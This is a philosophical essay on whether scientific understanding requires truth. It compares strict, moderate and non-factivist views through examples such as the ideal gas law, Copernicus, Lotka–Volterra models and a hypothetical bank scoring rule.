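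The gas example shows why this objection is serious. The derivation ignores both collisions between molecules and long-range forces, but a gas needs some kind of interaction to reach equilibrium, so the claim that interactions make no difference is false as it stands. Strevens could claim more narrowly that once a dilute gas is in equilibrium, interactions make almost no difference to how its pressure depends on its volume and temperature. This is true, but the van der Waals equation raises the problem again. Attraction lowers the pressure in the one-litre container by 3.6 bar, so it matters there, and the equation misrepresents it as an average pull. Perhaps departures from the average make little difference, but each such repair needs its own argument, and the critics doubt that a model's assumptions can always be assessed separately.

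### Helping without being part of the understanding

Lawler (2019), in *Scientific understanding and felicitous legitimate falsehoods*, defends what she calls the extraction view. She separates how a falsehood relates to the phenomenon from whether it belongs to the content of someone's understanding. On her view, falsehoods enable people to understand, but only the truths they extract with the help of those falsehoods are part of what they understand. Christopher Pincock similarly thinks that a genuine explanation consists of true propositions suitably related to what they explain, and that idealizations contribute in some other way.

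One such truth might be that each molecule in a dilute gas can be almost anywhere in the container, almost regardless of where the others are. This is enough to show why the law nearly holds. A physicist who has extracted this truth could give up the false assumption and still understand the law, much as the engineer could stop believing that Newton's laws are exact. A student who thinks that molecules have no effect on one another would understand less, even if she could write out the same derivation.

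Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, objects that idealizations do more than set up an explanation, because they represent the world as being a certain way. For example, biologists who use game theory to explain how cooperation evolves assume that a strategy spreads in proportion to its success, which ignores the genetics of inheritance. Potochnik thinks this misrepresentation is informative because it indicates that the actual system of inheritance does not stop the species from following the general pattern.

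Lawler could answer that what Potochnik describes is a truth that biologists extract. But the same answer could be given for almost any useful falsehood, which makes the extraction view hard to test. To avoid this, its defenders need to say in advance which claims belong to a person's understanding. One possible test is whether the person could give up the falsehood and still answer the same questions. The physicist could do this, but a biologist with no workable genetic model to replace the false assumption might not be able to.

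### Convenient but not epistemically valuable

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that the false parts of idealizations are merely convenient. On their view, these falsehoods make calculations easier or draw attention to something, but the understanding they provide does not give them epistemic value, the kind of value that true belief has. In defense, they try to show that a more accurate account would reach the same conclusions with more work, and that an idealization succeeds only where it approximates that account.

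For gases, the more accurate account is the virial equation. For one mole it is

PV / RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

B reflects interactions between pairs of molecules and C between groups of three, and physicists can keep adding terms to make the equation as precise as they like. In the carbon dioxide example, B is about −0.10 litres, calculated from the van der Waals constants, so the term B/V is −0.10 in a one-litre container but only −0.001 in a hundred-litre one. As the gas gets more dilute, the extra terms become negligible and the equation reduces to the ideal gas law, without anyone assuming that molecules do not interact. If the terms stayed large, setting the interactions to zero would be misleading.

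Sullivan and Khalifa make the same argument about Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of people on a grid and let them move if fewer than 30% of their neighbours were of their own type. The grid became segregated. The model assumes that everyone is free to move at no cost, and ignores the laws that once enforced segregation in cities such as Baltimore. Later researchers replaced the invented preferences with survey data and still found that preferences contribute to segregation. If they had found that preferences never contribute to segregation in real cities, Schelling's model would have given no reason to think otherwise.

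Sullivan and Khalifa argue that an idealization is not epistemically valuable merely because people would have missed the truth without it. In their deliberately silly example, people can see that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community of sentient beings that has banished him. The pretence leads them to a truth, but it would be odd to call it epistemically valuable.

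Khalifa co-wrote *Non-factive Understanding* with Doyle and others, though he now rejects its assumption that easier calculation has epistemic value. The paper argues that the virial equation does not eliminate idealization. To derive the ideal gas law from it, physicists let the number of molecules and the volume grow to infinity while keeping the density fixed, and no real container is infinite. But Sullivan and Khalifa require only approximate truth, and a mole contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules, so the difference from an infinite number hardly matters. This reply protects their view, but the view then gives less support to strict factivism, because an approximate truth can still be false.

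A more damaging objection is that people may be unable to use the accurate account at all. Sullivan and Khalifa can accept that scientists understand a phenomenon only through models they can follow, and that the idealized model is sometimes the only one they can follow. They insist that ease of use would still not be epistemically valuable. That is difficult to accept if nobody could have understood the phenomenon without the falsehood. Even if they are right about value, the falsehood could still be part of the understanding, and a strict factivist has to show that it isn't. Sullivan and Khalifa themselves claim only to have shifted the burden of proof.

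### True when properly interpreted

Roman Frigg and James Nguyen question whether people should read scientific models literally. A map reader uses a key to turn features of the map into claims about the land, so a centimetre may stand for a kilometre, and a blue line may stand for a river of any colour. In the same way, a key could turn "the molecules do not interact" into "the effect of interactions on the pressure approaches zero as the gas becomes more dilute", which is true. Alisa Bokulich, whom Sullivan and Khalifa discuss, similarly thinks that a fiction can explain something only if a "translation key" converts statements about the fiction into statements about the underlying structures or causes.

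This approach is more flexible than Strevens's because it doesn't have to translate every idealization into the claim that some factor is irrelevant. For example, the average pull in the van der Waals equation could stand for the total effect of attraction on the pressure, an effect that matters a great deal in the one-litre container.

This flexibility is also the account's main weakness, because with a suitable key even the phlogiston theory yields truths. "Burning wood gives off phlogiston" could stand for "burning wood takes up oxygen", and "the air is saturated with phlogiston" for "the air has little oxygen left". If any key is allowed, the truth requirement no longer excludes the theories that Hempel's condition was meant to exclude.

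A reasonable answer is that the key must be one that the model's users have. Physicists know how to translate the ideal gas model into claims about real gases, whereas eighteenth-century chemists meant their claims about phlogiston literally. But then two people with the same model can differ in what they understand. A student who takes the ideal gas model literally calculates the same pressures as her teacher, but she holds a false belief where her teacher holds a true one. An applicant would be in the student's position if the bank sent him the formula 3x + 3y − 9 without telling him that it is reliable only for ratings close to his own.

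## Moderate factivism and the central claims that must be true

Most people who understand a large subject have a few false beliefs about it. Suppose an auditor knows exactly how the loan model turns ratings into verdicts, but is wrong by a year about when the bank introduced it. A moderate factivist holds that this false belief can be part of her understanding without undermining it, because the belief isn't central.

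### Between two extremes

Carter and Gordon (2016), in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, argue for this position by ruling out the views on either side of it. On the weakest view, a person could understand a subject even if none of her beliefs about it were true. Carter and Gordon object that ordinary disagreements would then make no sense. If Ann claims that Bob understands quantum mechanics, and Carl thinks that Bob's books were full of false information, Carl will reject Ann's claim. He would have no reason to do so if understanding needed no truth. An elaborate, coherent delusion would also count as understanding on this view.

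The strict view, by contrast, is too demanding. It implies that an expert with one false belief about a minor part of her field does not understand the field at all, but people readily say that she does and treat understanding as a matter of degree.

Carter and Gordon conclude that only the central beliefs must be true, and they treat rejecting this requirement as a return to the weakest view. But there are positions in between. Bob's books were wrong about everything, so his case shows only that some, or perhaps most, of a person's beliefs must be true. Someone could also require only that the central beliefs be nearly true.

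### Three different conditions

Philosophers use "moderate factivism" and "quasi-factivism" for at least three conditions:

- Kvanvig's condition, as Carter and Gordon report it, is that a person understands a subject only if all her central beliefs about it are true.
- Khalifa's condition is that a person has at least minimal understanding of why p when she believes that q explains why p, and it is approximately true that q explains why p.
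- Doyle and colleagues define quasi-factivism by comparison. If a claim provides understanding of something, then either the claim is true, or people would understand the thing better by dropping the claim or replacing it with a more accurate one.

Kvanvig allows falsehoods only outside the central claims, whereas Khalifa allows even a central falsehood if it is small enough. Suppose a second auditor thinks that the loan model's pass mark is 11.9 when it is 12. All the scores are whole numbers, so her belief gives the right verdict for every applicant. The false belief is about as central as a belief about the model could be, so she fails Kvanvig's condition as stated. But she would explain each refusal almost correctly, which is enough for Khalifa.

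A third auditor knows the rule and the pass mark but thinks the bank refused the applicant at (3,3) for being under 18. Her central beliefs about the model are true, so she meets Kvanvig's condition for understanding it, but she doesn't meet Khalifa's condition for understanding this refusal. Khalifa has no separate condition for understanding systems, because he thinks that understanding a system is just having a lot of explanatory understanding.

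Under the third condition, a false claim can provide understanding, no matter how central it is, as long as there is something better. Doyle and colleagues give the example of Copernicus, who understood something about the planets although he thought their orbits were circular. Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, and astronomers understood more.

Khalifa's condition also depends on what he means by "explains". In *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* (2017), he holds that q correctly explains why p if and only if p is at least approximately true, q makes a difference to p, q meets one's reasonable requirements about what exists, and q satisfies local constraints that vary with the discipline and the inquirer's interests. He deliberately leaves the third requirement open. A scientific realist will want q to be approximately true, while an antirealist may ask only that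 q be right about everything observable, even if it is wrong about things like subatomic particles. An antirealist could therefore accept Khalifa's condition and still tolerate a great deal of falsehood.

### Being nearly true

In 2012, Moti Mizrahi argued against Elgin that scientific understanding is quasi-factive. He took her to be claiming that the ideal gas law is false, and replied that false assumptions in a law's derivation don't make the whole law false. He also pointed to the van der Waals equation, which explains where real gases depart from the ideal gas law and covers a wider range of conditions. In his view, scientists understand gases better as their accounts become more accurate.

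Doyle and colleagues answer that Elgin's argument requires only that the assumptions be false. They add that the van der Waals equation is a different regularity from the ideal gas law, so a scientist who understands the first doesn't necessarily understand the second any better.

Mizrahi and John Greco defend quasi-factivism in another way. The claim that molecules do not interact is false, but the claim that this is approximately true may be true, and perhaps the second claim provides the understanding. Greco compares it to saying that it is three o'clock when it is 3:01. Doyle and colleagues find no equivalent of the one-minute error for gases, because more than just a few molecules in a gas interact.

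A moderate factivist can measure the error in an assumption by its effects. For example, the assumption that molecules do not interact gives nearly the right pressure for a dilute gas but a completely wrong account of how the gas settles into equilibrium.

Planetary orbits also show that whether a claim is nearly true depends on what it has to be right about. The orbit of Mars is only about 0.4% narrower than it is long, so a circle has nearly the right shape. But the sun is about 9% of the way from the centre to the edge, so a circle centred on the sun describes the planet's changing distance from it much less accurately. Deciding what a claim has to be right about is already part of deciding what is central.

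### Understanding a theory and understanding the world

Moderate factivism seems to conflict with the fact that people can understand false theories. Carter and Gordon imagine Helena, an astronomy student who reads all of Ptolemy's main work, draws maps of his epicycles and gets full marks in the exam. The central claims of Ptolemy's astronomy are false, but it would be very odd to deny that Helena understands it. The same goes for a reader who has mastered the politics of Westeros, the fictional continent in George R. R. Martin's novels.

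Carter and Gordon's solution is that Helena has the true belief that *according to Ptolemy* the sun goes round the earth, not the false belief that it does. A historian can understand the phlogiston theory in the same way, but she would need true central beliefs about burning to understand combustion.

Joseph Priestley defended the phlogiston theory in the eighteenth century as an account of combustion. Khalifa thinks that scientists like him were at best "on the right track" and lacked "full-blown scientific understanding". In their review of Khalifa's book, also titled *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, De Regt and Höhl object that scientists have abandoned many successful theories as false, so today's theories may be false too. If so, nobody may have scientific understanding yet.

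Khalifa could accept that conclusion as a possibility. If current theories turn out to be as wrong as the phlogiston theory, it seems right that scientists didn't understand what they thought they did, just as they didn't know what they thought they knew. The objection is also weaker if understanding requires only approximate truth, because a theory that scientists later correct may still have been nearly right.

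In Carter and Gordon's version of the distinction, a person understands a false theory only if she believes that its central claims are false. Strangely, Helena would then stop understanding Ptolemy's theory if she came to believe it, even though she could still draw every epicycle. Ptolemy presumably didn't understand it either, since he believed it. If Helena suspended judgement, Carter and Gordon would say she has a "dispositional understanding" that becomes active once she judges the theory false.

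Their reason is that someone who believes Ptolemy's theory has false beliefs about the cosmos as well as true beliefs about what Ptolemy claimed. But the false beliefs are about a different subject from the true ones. It is simpler to say that Ptolemy understood his own theory but misunderstood the cosmos.

### The creationist teacher

Helena understands a false theory that she rejects, whereas Stella, a teacher in an example by Jennifer Lackey, rejects a true one. In Carter and Gordon's version of the example, Stella is a university professor. She is a devout Christian who believes on faith that evolutionary theory is false, though she admits that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly favours it. She reads the current journals and teaches graduate seminars on evolution, and her colleagues admire her sense of how the theory fits together.

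In the example, Stella has a false belief about a central matter in evolution, that modern humans did not evolve from *Homo erectus*. Most people would probably still say that she understands evolution. Either a person can understand a subject despite false central beliefs, or Stella doesn't understand evolution. Carter and Gordon conclude that she doesn't.

To avoid assuming what they want to prove, Carter and Gordon rely on Alison Hills's account of understanding why p. On this account, someone who understands why p can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also infer p from the reason for it, draw similar conclusions from similar reasons, and give the right explanation when told that p or something similar is true. Carter and Gordon think that Stella can do the first two things but can't draw the conclusions. When she works out what the theory implies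 about a new case, she learns only that *according to evolutionary theory* such a thing happened, and adds that it didn't. Her expertise therefore rarely leads her to a new truth about living things.

They also explain why she seems to understand. She acts as if the theory were true when she is in the classroom, and she has achieved what Wayne Riggs calls intelligibility. This means seeing how a body of information fits together, whether or not any of it is true. A juror can gain intelligibility from a dishonest lawyer's invented story.

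Stella's failure could be one of belief rather than ability. She can work out what the theory implies as well as any of her colleagues, but she doesn't believe the result. Carter and Gordon make this harder to dismiss by adding a second professor, Bella, who studies evolution only for the salary and has never considered whether it is true. They don't decide whether she understands it. If she does, understanding the theory doesn't require believing it, though disbelieving it may still prevent understanding.

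Stella's case matters for idealizations because, when she teaches, she could be said to accept evolutionary theory without believing it, as a physicist accepts the assumption that molecules do not interact. If the central claims that must be true are those a person *believes*, the physicist's assumption does not count against her understanding, but Stella fails to meet the requirement because she does not believe the theory. If they are the claims a person *accepts*, Stella may meet the requirement, but the physicist has accepted a falsehood that her derivation depends on. A moderate factivist who wants to excuse idealizations because nobody believes them should therefore agree with Carter and Gordon that Stella's disbelief counts against her.

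That verdict is easier to accept with the distinction they used for Helena. Stella understands evolutionary theory, as her seminars show, but she doesn't understand how humans came to exist, because her account of it is wrong. Carter and Gordon deny that she understands either, but their argument supports only the second denial.

### What makes a claim central

Carter and Gordon leave open what makes a belief central and how to distinguish a peripheral belief from one outside the subject. The auditor's mistaken belief about the date could be either.

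One way to decide which claims are central is by their explanatory weight. A claim is central if it concerns something that makes a large difference to what a person is trying to understand. Claims about how the bank combines the ratings would then be central, because most of the verdicts depend on how it does so. Claims about the forces between molecules in a dilute gas would be peripheral, because those forces hardly affect the pressure.

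Another way to judge whether a claim is central is to count the claims that depend on it. This gives the same result for the broker who thinks that the bank adds the ratings and makes exceptions for four pairs. She reaches the other 32 verdicts by adding, so the false belief is central to her account. Phlogiston is also central for Priestley, because nearly all his explanations of burning involved it. But the result for the dilute gas is reversed. The assumption that molecules do not interact now counts as central, because the usual derivation of the gas law depends on it.

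Dependence is a poor test here because it partly reflects how someone has arranged her argument. A physicist who derives the same law from the virial equation doesn't need the assumption, although the gas is the same. Explanatory weight is the better test because it doesn't vary with the derivation in this way.

Daniel Wilkenfeld gives a third answer, that pragmatic considerations determine which beliefs are central. A broker who only wants to place clients needs the right verdict for each of the 36 pairs of ratings, and she has them all. Her belief about addition is peripheral for that purpose, but it becomes central if the bank hires her to redesign the model.

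Here are the results for the broker's belief and for two idealizations.

| False claim | By explanatory weight | By dependent claims | By purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank adds the ratings | central | central | peripheral for placing clients, central for redesigning the model |
| Molecules in a dilute gas do not interact | peripheral | central | peripheral for predicting pressure, central for explaining how the gas reaches equilibrium |
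| Atoms in liquid helium do not interact | central | central | peripheral for predicting that a transition occurs, central for explaining frictionless flow |

Doyle and colleagues use liquid helium to show that an assumption can be useful without being even approximately true. Physicists can treat helium-4 as a gas of non-interacting atoms, although it is a liquid whose atoms interact strongly. This model predicts that at 3.3 K the helium becomes a Bose condensate, in which a large share of the atoms occupy the same quantum state. Real helium-4 goes through such a transition at 2.17 K and becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction. The predicted temperature is about 50% too high, but the model correctly predicts that there is a transition.

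A moderate factivist can reply that the central claim is that helium-4 atoms can collect in a single quantum state when they are cold enough. That claim is true, and a physicist who knows it understands something about the transition. The false assumption that the atoms do not interact only helps her estimate the transition temperature, and the estimate is poor. The assumption also hinders her understanding of the superfluid, because a gas of non-interacting atoms would not flow without friction even after it had condensed. Where the assumption is seriously wrong about something central, physicists seem not to understand that thing, as a moderate factivist would expect.

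The van der Waals equation is a harder case, because attraction explains much of a dense gas's behaviour and the equation misrepresents it. The moderate factivist could say that the equation makes a true central claim, that attraction lowers the pressure, and a false peripheral one, that every molecule is subject to the same average pull. But this assumes that people can separate the true and false parts of a model's claims, which critics of the strict view have already disputed. Khalifa's condition may work better here, because he can call the whole explanation approximately true without dividing it up.

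### Whether a purpose-relative centre is still factivism

If purposes decide which claims are central, moderate factivism comes close to a non-factivist view it is supposed to exclude. Potochnik defends such a view in *Idealization and Many Aims*, arguing that idealizations promote genuine understanding when they misrepresent difference-makers that are unimportant to researchers' immediate interests. A moderate factivist who follows Wilkenfeld can allow the same idealizations and call them peripheral.

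One of Potochnik's examples, from *Abandoning Veritism*, shows how much the central claims can vary with the question being asked. In North America, mountain bluebirds settle early in areas burned by wildfire, and the more aggressive western bluebirds later displace them. One biologist may ask how changing access to resources brings the western birds in, and another may ask whether interbreeding affects the two species. The first can probably simplify the birds' genetics drastically, but the second can't. Both can understand what is happening, even though their models contain different falsehoods. Potochnik also agrees that explanations must meet some accuracy requirement, so she doesn't think every falsehood is acceptable.

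The two views still differ over why these falsehoods are valuable. For Potochnik, an idealization contributes to understanding by being false, whereas a moderate factivist need only tolerate it. The views can also differ over particular cases if the moderate factivist holds that a person's purpose determines which questions she wants to answer, and requires her answers to be true. Suppose the broker becomes curious about how the bank combines the ratings and arrives at a false answer. Even if no client ever loses a loan because of it, the moderate factivist must say that she doesn't understand how the bank combines them, but a non-factivist who allows even central falsehoods could say that she does.

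This difference disappears if the purpose is only practical success, however a person achieves it. A false belief then counts as peripheral whenever it does no damage, and no claim about how the bank combines the ratings has to be true for the broker who only places clients. Khalifa avoids this by limiting what context can change. He says he understands, by the standards of the road, why his car moves, because he knows how to use the accelerator, but he doesn't understand it by the standards of a repair shop. Context decides how close a person must come to ideal understanding, but it can't lower the standard below minimal understanding, which always requires an explanation that is at least approximately correct.

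## Non-factivism and useful falsehoods

Catherine Elgin thinks people can understand things without even the approximate correctness that Khalifa requires. She has argued since 2004 that central parts of an understanding may be false, and that some of them are useful because they are false. Henk de Regt, Victor Gijsbers and Angela Potochnik have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. None of them accepts just any falsehood, so each has to say what separates the useful ones from the rest.

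### False theories and scientific progress

Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, argues that a truth requirement fits neither how people attribute understanding nor how science is practiced. She calls her opponents veritists. Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, finds two claims in their position: that a state such as true belief or knowledge is what fundamentally has epistemic value, and that truth is the aim of belief. Elgin mainly attacks the claim about value.

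In one argument, Elgin concludes from the history of science that understanding can grow through a series of theories whose central claims are false. A central claim of Copernicus's astronomy was that the earth travels round the sun in a circle. This is false, yet astronomers who gave up Ptolemy's system for his came to understand the heavens better.

A factivist might reply that people credit Copernicus with understanding only as a courtesy, much as they still call a retired colonel "Colonel". Elgin, who associates this reply with Kvanvig, rejects it as ad hoc. Gordon (2019) agrees in *Elgin on understanding*, arguing that astronomers gained so much from Copernicus that factivists would have to show why this attribution is only honorary.

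Gordon suggests that factivists should be more specific about what Copernicus understood. Physicists think that about 70% of the universe is dark energy, which nobody understands, so it is no criticism of Copernicus to say that he didn't understand the cosmos. He may still have understood how the earth and the sun are related. He wrongly thought that the sun has a fixed place in the universe, but that mistake isn't central to this narrower subject.

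The circular orbit, however, is central to Copernicus's theory. The earth's actual orbit is only about 0.014% narrower than it is long, and the sun is less than 2% of the way from the centre to the edge, so a circle is nearly right. The theory is a counterexample to Kvanvig's condition, which requires central claims to be true, but not to Khalifa's, which accepts approximate truth.

### Felicitous falsehoods

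Elgin's other main argument concerns models that scientists know to be false. In *True Enough* (2017), she calls them "epistemically felicitous falsehoods" and treats them as central to scientific understanding. A felicitous falsehood misrepresents its target in a way that helps people notice a feature of it they would otherwise miss. Elgin also counts a diagram as a falsehood if it represents a thing as other than it is, even though diagrams are, strictly speaking, neither true nor false.

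Astronomers who calculate a planet's path may treat the planet as a point with mass but no size. For Elgin this is "true enough", because the departure from the facts does no harm for that purpose. It would not be true enough for a geologist. A model can also be true enough in different ways, and Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, complains that philosophers who call models "approximations" run several of them together:

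- The model may be slightly wrong in every case.
- It may be right, or nearly right, in almost every case, with a few outliers.
- It may be right mainly in the cases that scientists care about. Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one material into another, is accurate only for materials with the same optical properties in every direction. Most materials are not like that.
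- It may be right about a group and wrong about each member. No car buyer is perfectly rational, but a model of rational buyers can predict the market if people's quirks cancel out.

The last case raises a difficulty for Khalifa's condition, because the model of rational buyers is approximately true of the market but not of any individual buyer. He therefore has to specify what an explanation must be approximately true of.

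Elgin also thinks scientists are right to keep using idealized models even when they have more accurate ones, as physicists do when they use the ideal gas law instead of the virial equation. She justifies this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should not give more information than the purpose requires. A physicist who presents the full virial equation for a dilute gas leads her audience to think that the extra terms matter. Similarly, a textbook that restricted Snell's law to the materials it strictly fits would lead readers to think the law is no help with other materials, though it is often approximately right for them.

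Nawar replies that a speaker can cancel such a suggestion by adding that the law is a good rule of thumb elsewhere. He also thinks that what a sentence suggests to a listener is irrelevant to what the speaker understands. Elgin thinks the maxim applies to thought as well as conversation, because people grasp how the relevant factors are related more easily when the irrelevant ones are set aside. That is plausible, but it only supports leaving things out. Elgin notes that every representation omits something, and an incomplete description can still be true.

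She borrows an argument from Paul Teller that some falsehood is unavoidable. The speed of sound in air depends on the temperature, and no sample of air has a perfectly uniform temperature. If a room is 20 °C at the floor and 22 °C at the ceiling, the speed varies from about 343.2 to 344.4 metres per second. Any single exact figure is false of the room as a whole unless the physicist pretends that the air is uniform. But the physicist could truly say that the speed is between 343 and 345 metres per second. So scientists sometimes have to choose between truth and precision, and they can choose truth.

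### Exemplification and the subway map

To explain how people learn from an inaccurate model, Elgin uses the idea of exemplification, which she takes from Nelson Goodman. Something exemplifies a feature if it has the feature and refers to it. A paint sample, for example, has a colour and refers to that colour. It also has a size and shape, but a customer knows to ignore those.

A subway map exemplifies the order of the stations and the connections between the lines, but not the distances between stations or the curves of the tunnels. If the designer drew it to scale, the stations in the city centre would crowd together and the suburban ones would need a much larger sheet. De Regt also compares models to maps, which would be hard to use if they were too accurate. A passenger who knows how to read the map can plan a journey and find another route when a line closes. A tourist who takes it for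 a scale drawing may change trains twice to reach a station five minutes' walk away.

The subway map illustrates exemplification well, but it is weak evidence for non-factivism, because a passenger who reads it correctly draws only true conclusions from it. Elgin says something similar about diagrams of Kepler's first law, which usually make the earth's orbit much more elongated than it is. The diagrams would be badly wrong if read as showing the orbit's exact shape, but they exemplify only the fact that it is an ellipse, and "under that interpretation the models are correct". A moderate factivist could say the same of the map.

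A false assumption has a larger role in the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, because biologists use it in the calculation. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators, the model is

rate of change of x = ax − bxy

rate of change of y = cxy − my

Here a is the rate at which the prey would multiply without predators, and m is the rate at which the predators would die out without prey. The numbers b and c determine how much each encounter reduces the prey population and increases the predator population. The term bxy implies that a predator never gets full, because it eats twice as much whenever there are twice as many prey.

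Both populations rise and fall in cycles. Over a full cycle, the average number of prey is m/c and the average number of predators is a/b. With a = 0.5, b = 0.01, c = 0.001 and m = 0.4, the averages are 400 prey and 50 predators. Suppose boats catch both species at a rate of 0.1 a year, which lowers a to 0.4 and raises m to 0.5. The averages become 500 prey and 40 predators. Few people would guess that fishing both species at the same rate increases the average number of prey.

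Following R. I. G. Hughes, Elgin describes how scientists use such a model in three steps. First, the model denotes something, such as the fish in the Adriatic. Second, the biologist reasons with it according to its own rules, as in the calculation above. Third, she attributes some of the results to the fish. She concludes that their numbers follow this pattern, but not that sharks are never full.

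The same equations can describe cheetahs and gazelles or, in Elgin's example, predatory lenders and needy borrowers. A detailed account of each pair would be more accurate, but it would hide what the pairs have in common. Strevens regards the model as incomplete because it omits the mechanisms that change the population sizes of a particular pair of species. Elgin thinks biologists learn something important from this omission, which is that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. To learn this, they also have to check that real predators, which get full, unlike those in the model, follow the pattern closely enough.

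### Potochnik's argument from patterns

In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik distinguishes an idealization, such as the assumption that molecules do not interact, from the idealized representation that scientists build with it, such as the ideal gas law. The representation should be approximately true, but the idealization need not be. She grants that an assumption's falsity can't make an explanation more accurate. But an explanation also has to produce understanding, and a falsehood can help by removing details that would hide a pattern. For example, biologists' game-theoretic account of cooperation relies on a false assumption about inheritance. Replacing that assumption with the real genetics of one species would make the account more accurate, but it would no longer show what cooperating bacteria have in common with cooperating governments.

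Potochnik names three features of science that a truth requirement leaves unexplained:

- Scientists keep idealized explanations when more realistic ones are available.
- They often have several accounts of the same phenomenon, each suited to a different research project.
- Their explanations reflect the interests of the people who developed them, although those interests can't affect what is true.

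She argues that if truth or approximate truth were the aim, scientists should remove idealizations when they can and combine their separate accounts into one realistic account, but they rarely do.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that more truth always brings more understanding. It is weaker against someone who merely requires truth, because a requirement to say only true things doesn't determine which true things to say. Two historians with different interests can write different histories of the same war without either writing anything false. Sullivan and Khalifa would say that the idealizations scientists keep are convenient.

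Models that contradict each other are harder for a factivist to accommodate. In one of Elgin's examples, physicists model the atomic nucleus as a liquid drop for some purposes and as a set of shells for others. Particles interact strongly with their neighbours in the drop model but move almost independently in the shell model, so the two models can't both be literally true of the same nucleus. The factivist therefore has to identify something true that physicists learn from each model, and can't just say that the models answer different questions.

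Potochnik wants philosophers to stop treating a truth requirement as the obvious view, one they should give up only under pressure, though she doesn't claim to have shown that it is untenable. She accepts an accuracy requirement that allows some of what contributes to an explanation to be neither true nor nearly true.

Potochnik considers one compromise, based on Adrian Currie's remark that scientists say a great deal that is true of patterns, even if little of it is strictly true of phenomena. She answers that scientists set out to explain the gas itself, and no real gas consists of points that do not interact. A factivist could reply that if a gas conforms closely to a pattern, that is also a fact about the gas.

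Elgin and Potochnik disagree about why science needs idealizations. Potochnik thinks it needs them because the world is complicated and human minds are limited. Elgin thinks this makes models sound like crutches, and prefers to compare them to calculus, which nobody regards as a regrettable aid. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin (2018) says that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealized models to understand the patterns in moving fluids or animal populations. It is hard to see why, since a God who knew everything would already know every pattern and exactly how far each case departs from it. Potochnik's explanation is more plausible, but accepting it makes it easier to call the benefit of idealization a convenience for limited minds.

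### What makes a false theory acceptable

For de Regt (2015), understanding a phenomenon is a skill, the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave. The crucial condition is that the theory be intelligible, which means it has qualities scientists value because they make models easier to build. According to Páez, de Regt also requires that the inferences people draw from the theory be internally consistent and empirically adequate, which means roughly that they fit the observations. A false theory can satisfy all three conditions.

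If false theories can provide understanding, some conspiracy theories apparently can too. Suppose a rejected applicant believes that the bank refuses people from her street out of spite, and approves a few of them to hide it. Her theory is simple, consistent and compatible with every verdict so far, and it may give her a strong feeling of insight. De Regt can answer that she lacks the skill that understanding requires. She could explain either verdict on the next applicant equally well afterwards, so her theory doesn't help her predict which it will be, however insightful it feels.

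In *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*, De Regt and Gijsbers (2017) replace the truth requirement with effectiveness, which they define as a tendency to produce useful scientific outcomes, including "correct predictions, successful practical applications and fruitful ideas for further research" (quoted in Gurova, 2021, *The Uses of Truth*). General relativity is effective because it correctly predicted how the sun bends starlight, and because satellite navigation would be inaccurate without its corrections. Newton's theory of gravitation and the phlogiston theory also count as effective, but astrology and the theory that angels push the planets do not.

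The angels are harder to exclude than this suggests. Someone could believe that angels push the planets along exactly the paths that Newton's laws predict, and her predictions would be as good as Newton's. To deny that she understands why the planets move as they do, de Regt and Gijsbers would have to separate the part of her theory that produces the predictions from the part that contributes nothing. A factivist does much the same when looking for the true part of a false theory.

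Elgin's conditions are more demanding. In her 2018 account, a person understands a topic when she reflectively endorses a network of commitments that is grounded in fact, responds properly to evidence and supports non-trivial inferences. The applicant's theory that the bank is spiteful doesn't meet these conditions, because she lets no verdict count against it.

The endorsement condition rules out coherent stories that a person has merely made up. Gordon adapts an example from Wayne Riggs in which a man can't understand why his friend is terrified of water. The man invents a detailed story in which the friend's parents punished their son harshly near water, and he can draw many inferences from it. He doesn't understand the fear while this is just a story, even if it happens to be true. He may come to understand it once he has evidence for the story and commits himself to it.

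It is less clear what "grounded in fact" requires. If it meant that the central commitments must be true, Elgin would be a moderate factivist. If it meant only that they must fit the evidence, a clever enough conspiracy theorist might meet the requirement. Her account of exemplification suggests a requirement between these two, because a good model's target must have the features that the model exemplifies. This is a kind of truth requirement, but it applies to what people learn from a model rather than to the model's assumptions.

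### Whether the useful part is always a truth

Nawar argues that for every useful falsehood, there is a truth that can serve the same purpose. For example, a physicist can accept that the size of molecules is irrelevant under certain conditions, rather than that they have no size. Someone who recognizes that a claim is an idealization also understands more than someone who takes it literally, and what she recognizes is true.

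This reply works well for some of Elgin's examples. Chance affects which genes spread in any finite population, so biologists often model a species as having infinitely many members. Elgin points out that they do this to find out how genes would spread without chance. The answer is a truth about what would happen under conditions that never occur, so a factivist can include it in the biologists' understanding.

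A dripping tap is a harder case. Shortly before a drop breaks off, the thread of water above it is much longer than it is wide. Physicists treat the thread as a line and ignore gravity, which gives them equations they can solve. Elgin takes this example from Potochnik, who uses it to show why different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point. Nawar's method would replace the claim that the thread is a line with the true claim that treating it as a line gives the right shape. But someone who knew only this wouldn't know why the shapes are the same. To see why, they would have to follow the calculation, which still treats the thread as a line.

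Nawar's second reply doesn't depend on replacing the falsehood. Elgin says people should *accept* felicitous falsehoods as premises, not believe them. Nawar points out that a veritist can give the same advice, because veritism condemns only false beliefs. Like a reliable instrument, reasoning from a falsehood can have instrumental value if it leads to true beliefs.

Nawar adds that veritists needn't regard all false beliefs as equally bad. The Shard, a skyscraper in London, is 310 metres high. Somebody who thinks it is 305 metres high is wrong, but many truths follow from her belief, for example that it is more than 300 metres high. He admits that veritists still need a good measure of closeness to the truth, and that the existing ones face serious objections.

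### What still divides the two sides

Factivists and non-factivists can now agree on nearly everything about a physicist who uses the ideal gas model. She has true beliefs about real gases, accepts the assumption that molecules do not interact while knowing it is false, and can work out how the pressure would change if the volume did. Elgin counts the false assumption as part of her understanding, whereas Lawler counts it as something that helped her achieve it. No further fact about the physicist or the gas would settle this disagreement, because Elgin and Lawler use different rules for what counts as part of understanding.

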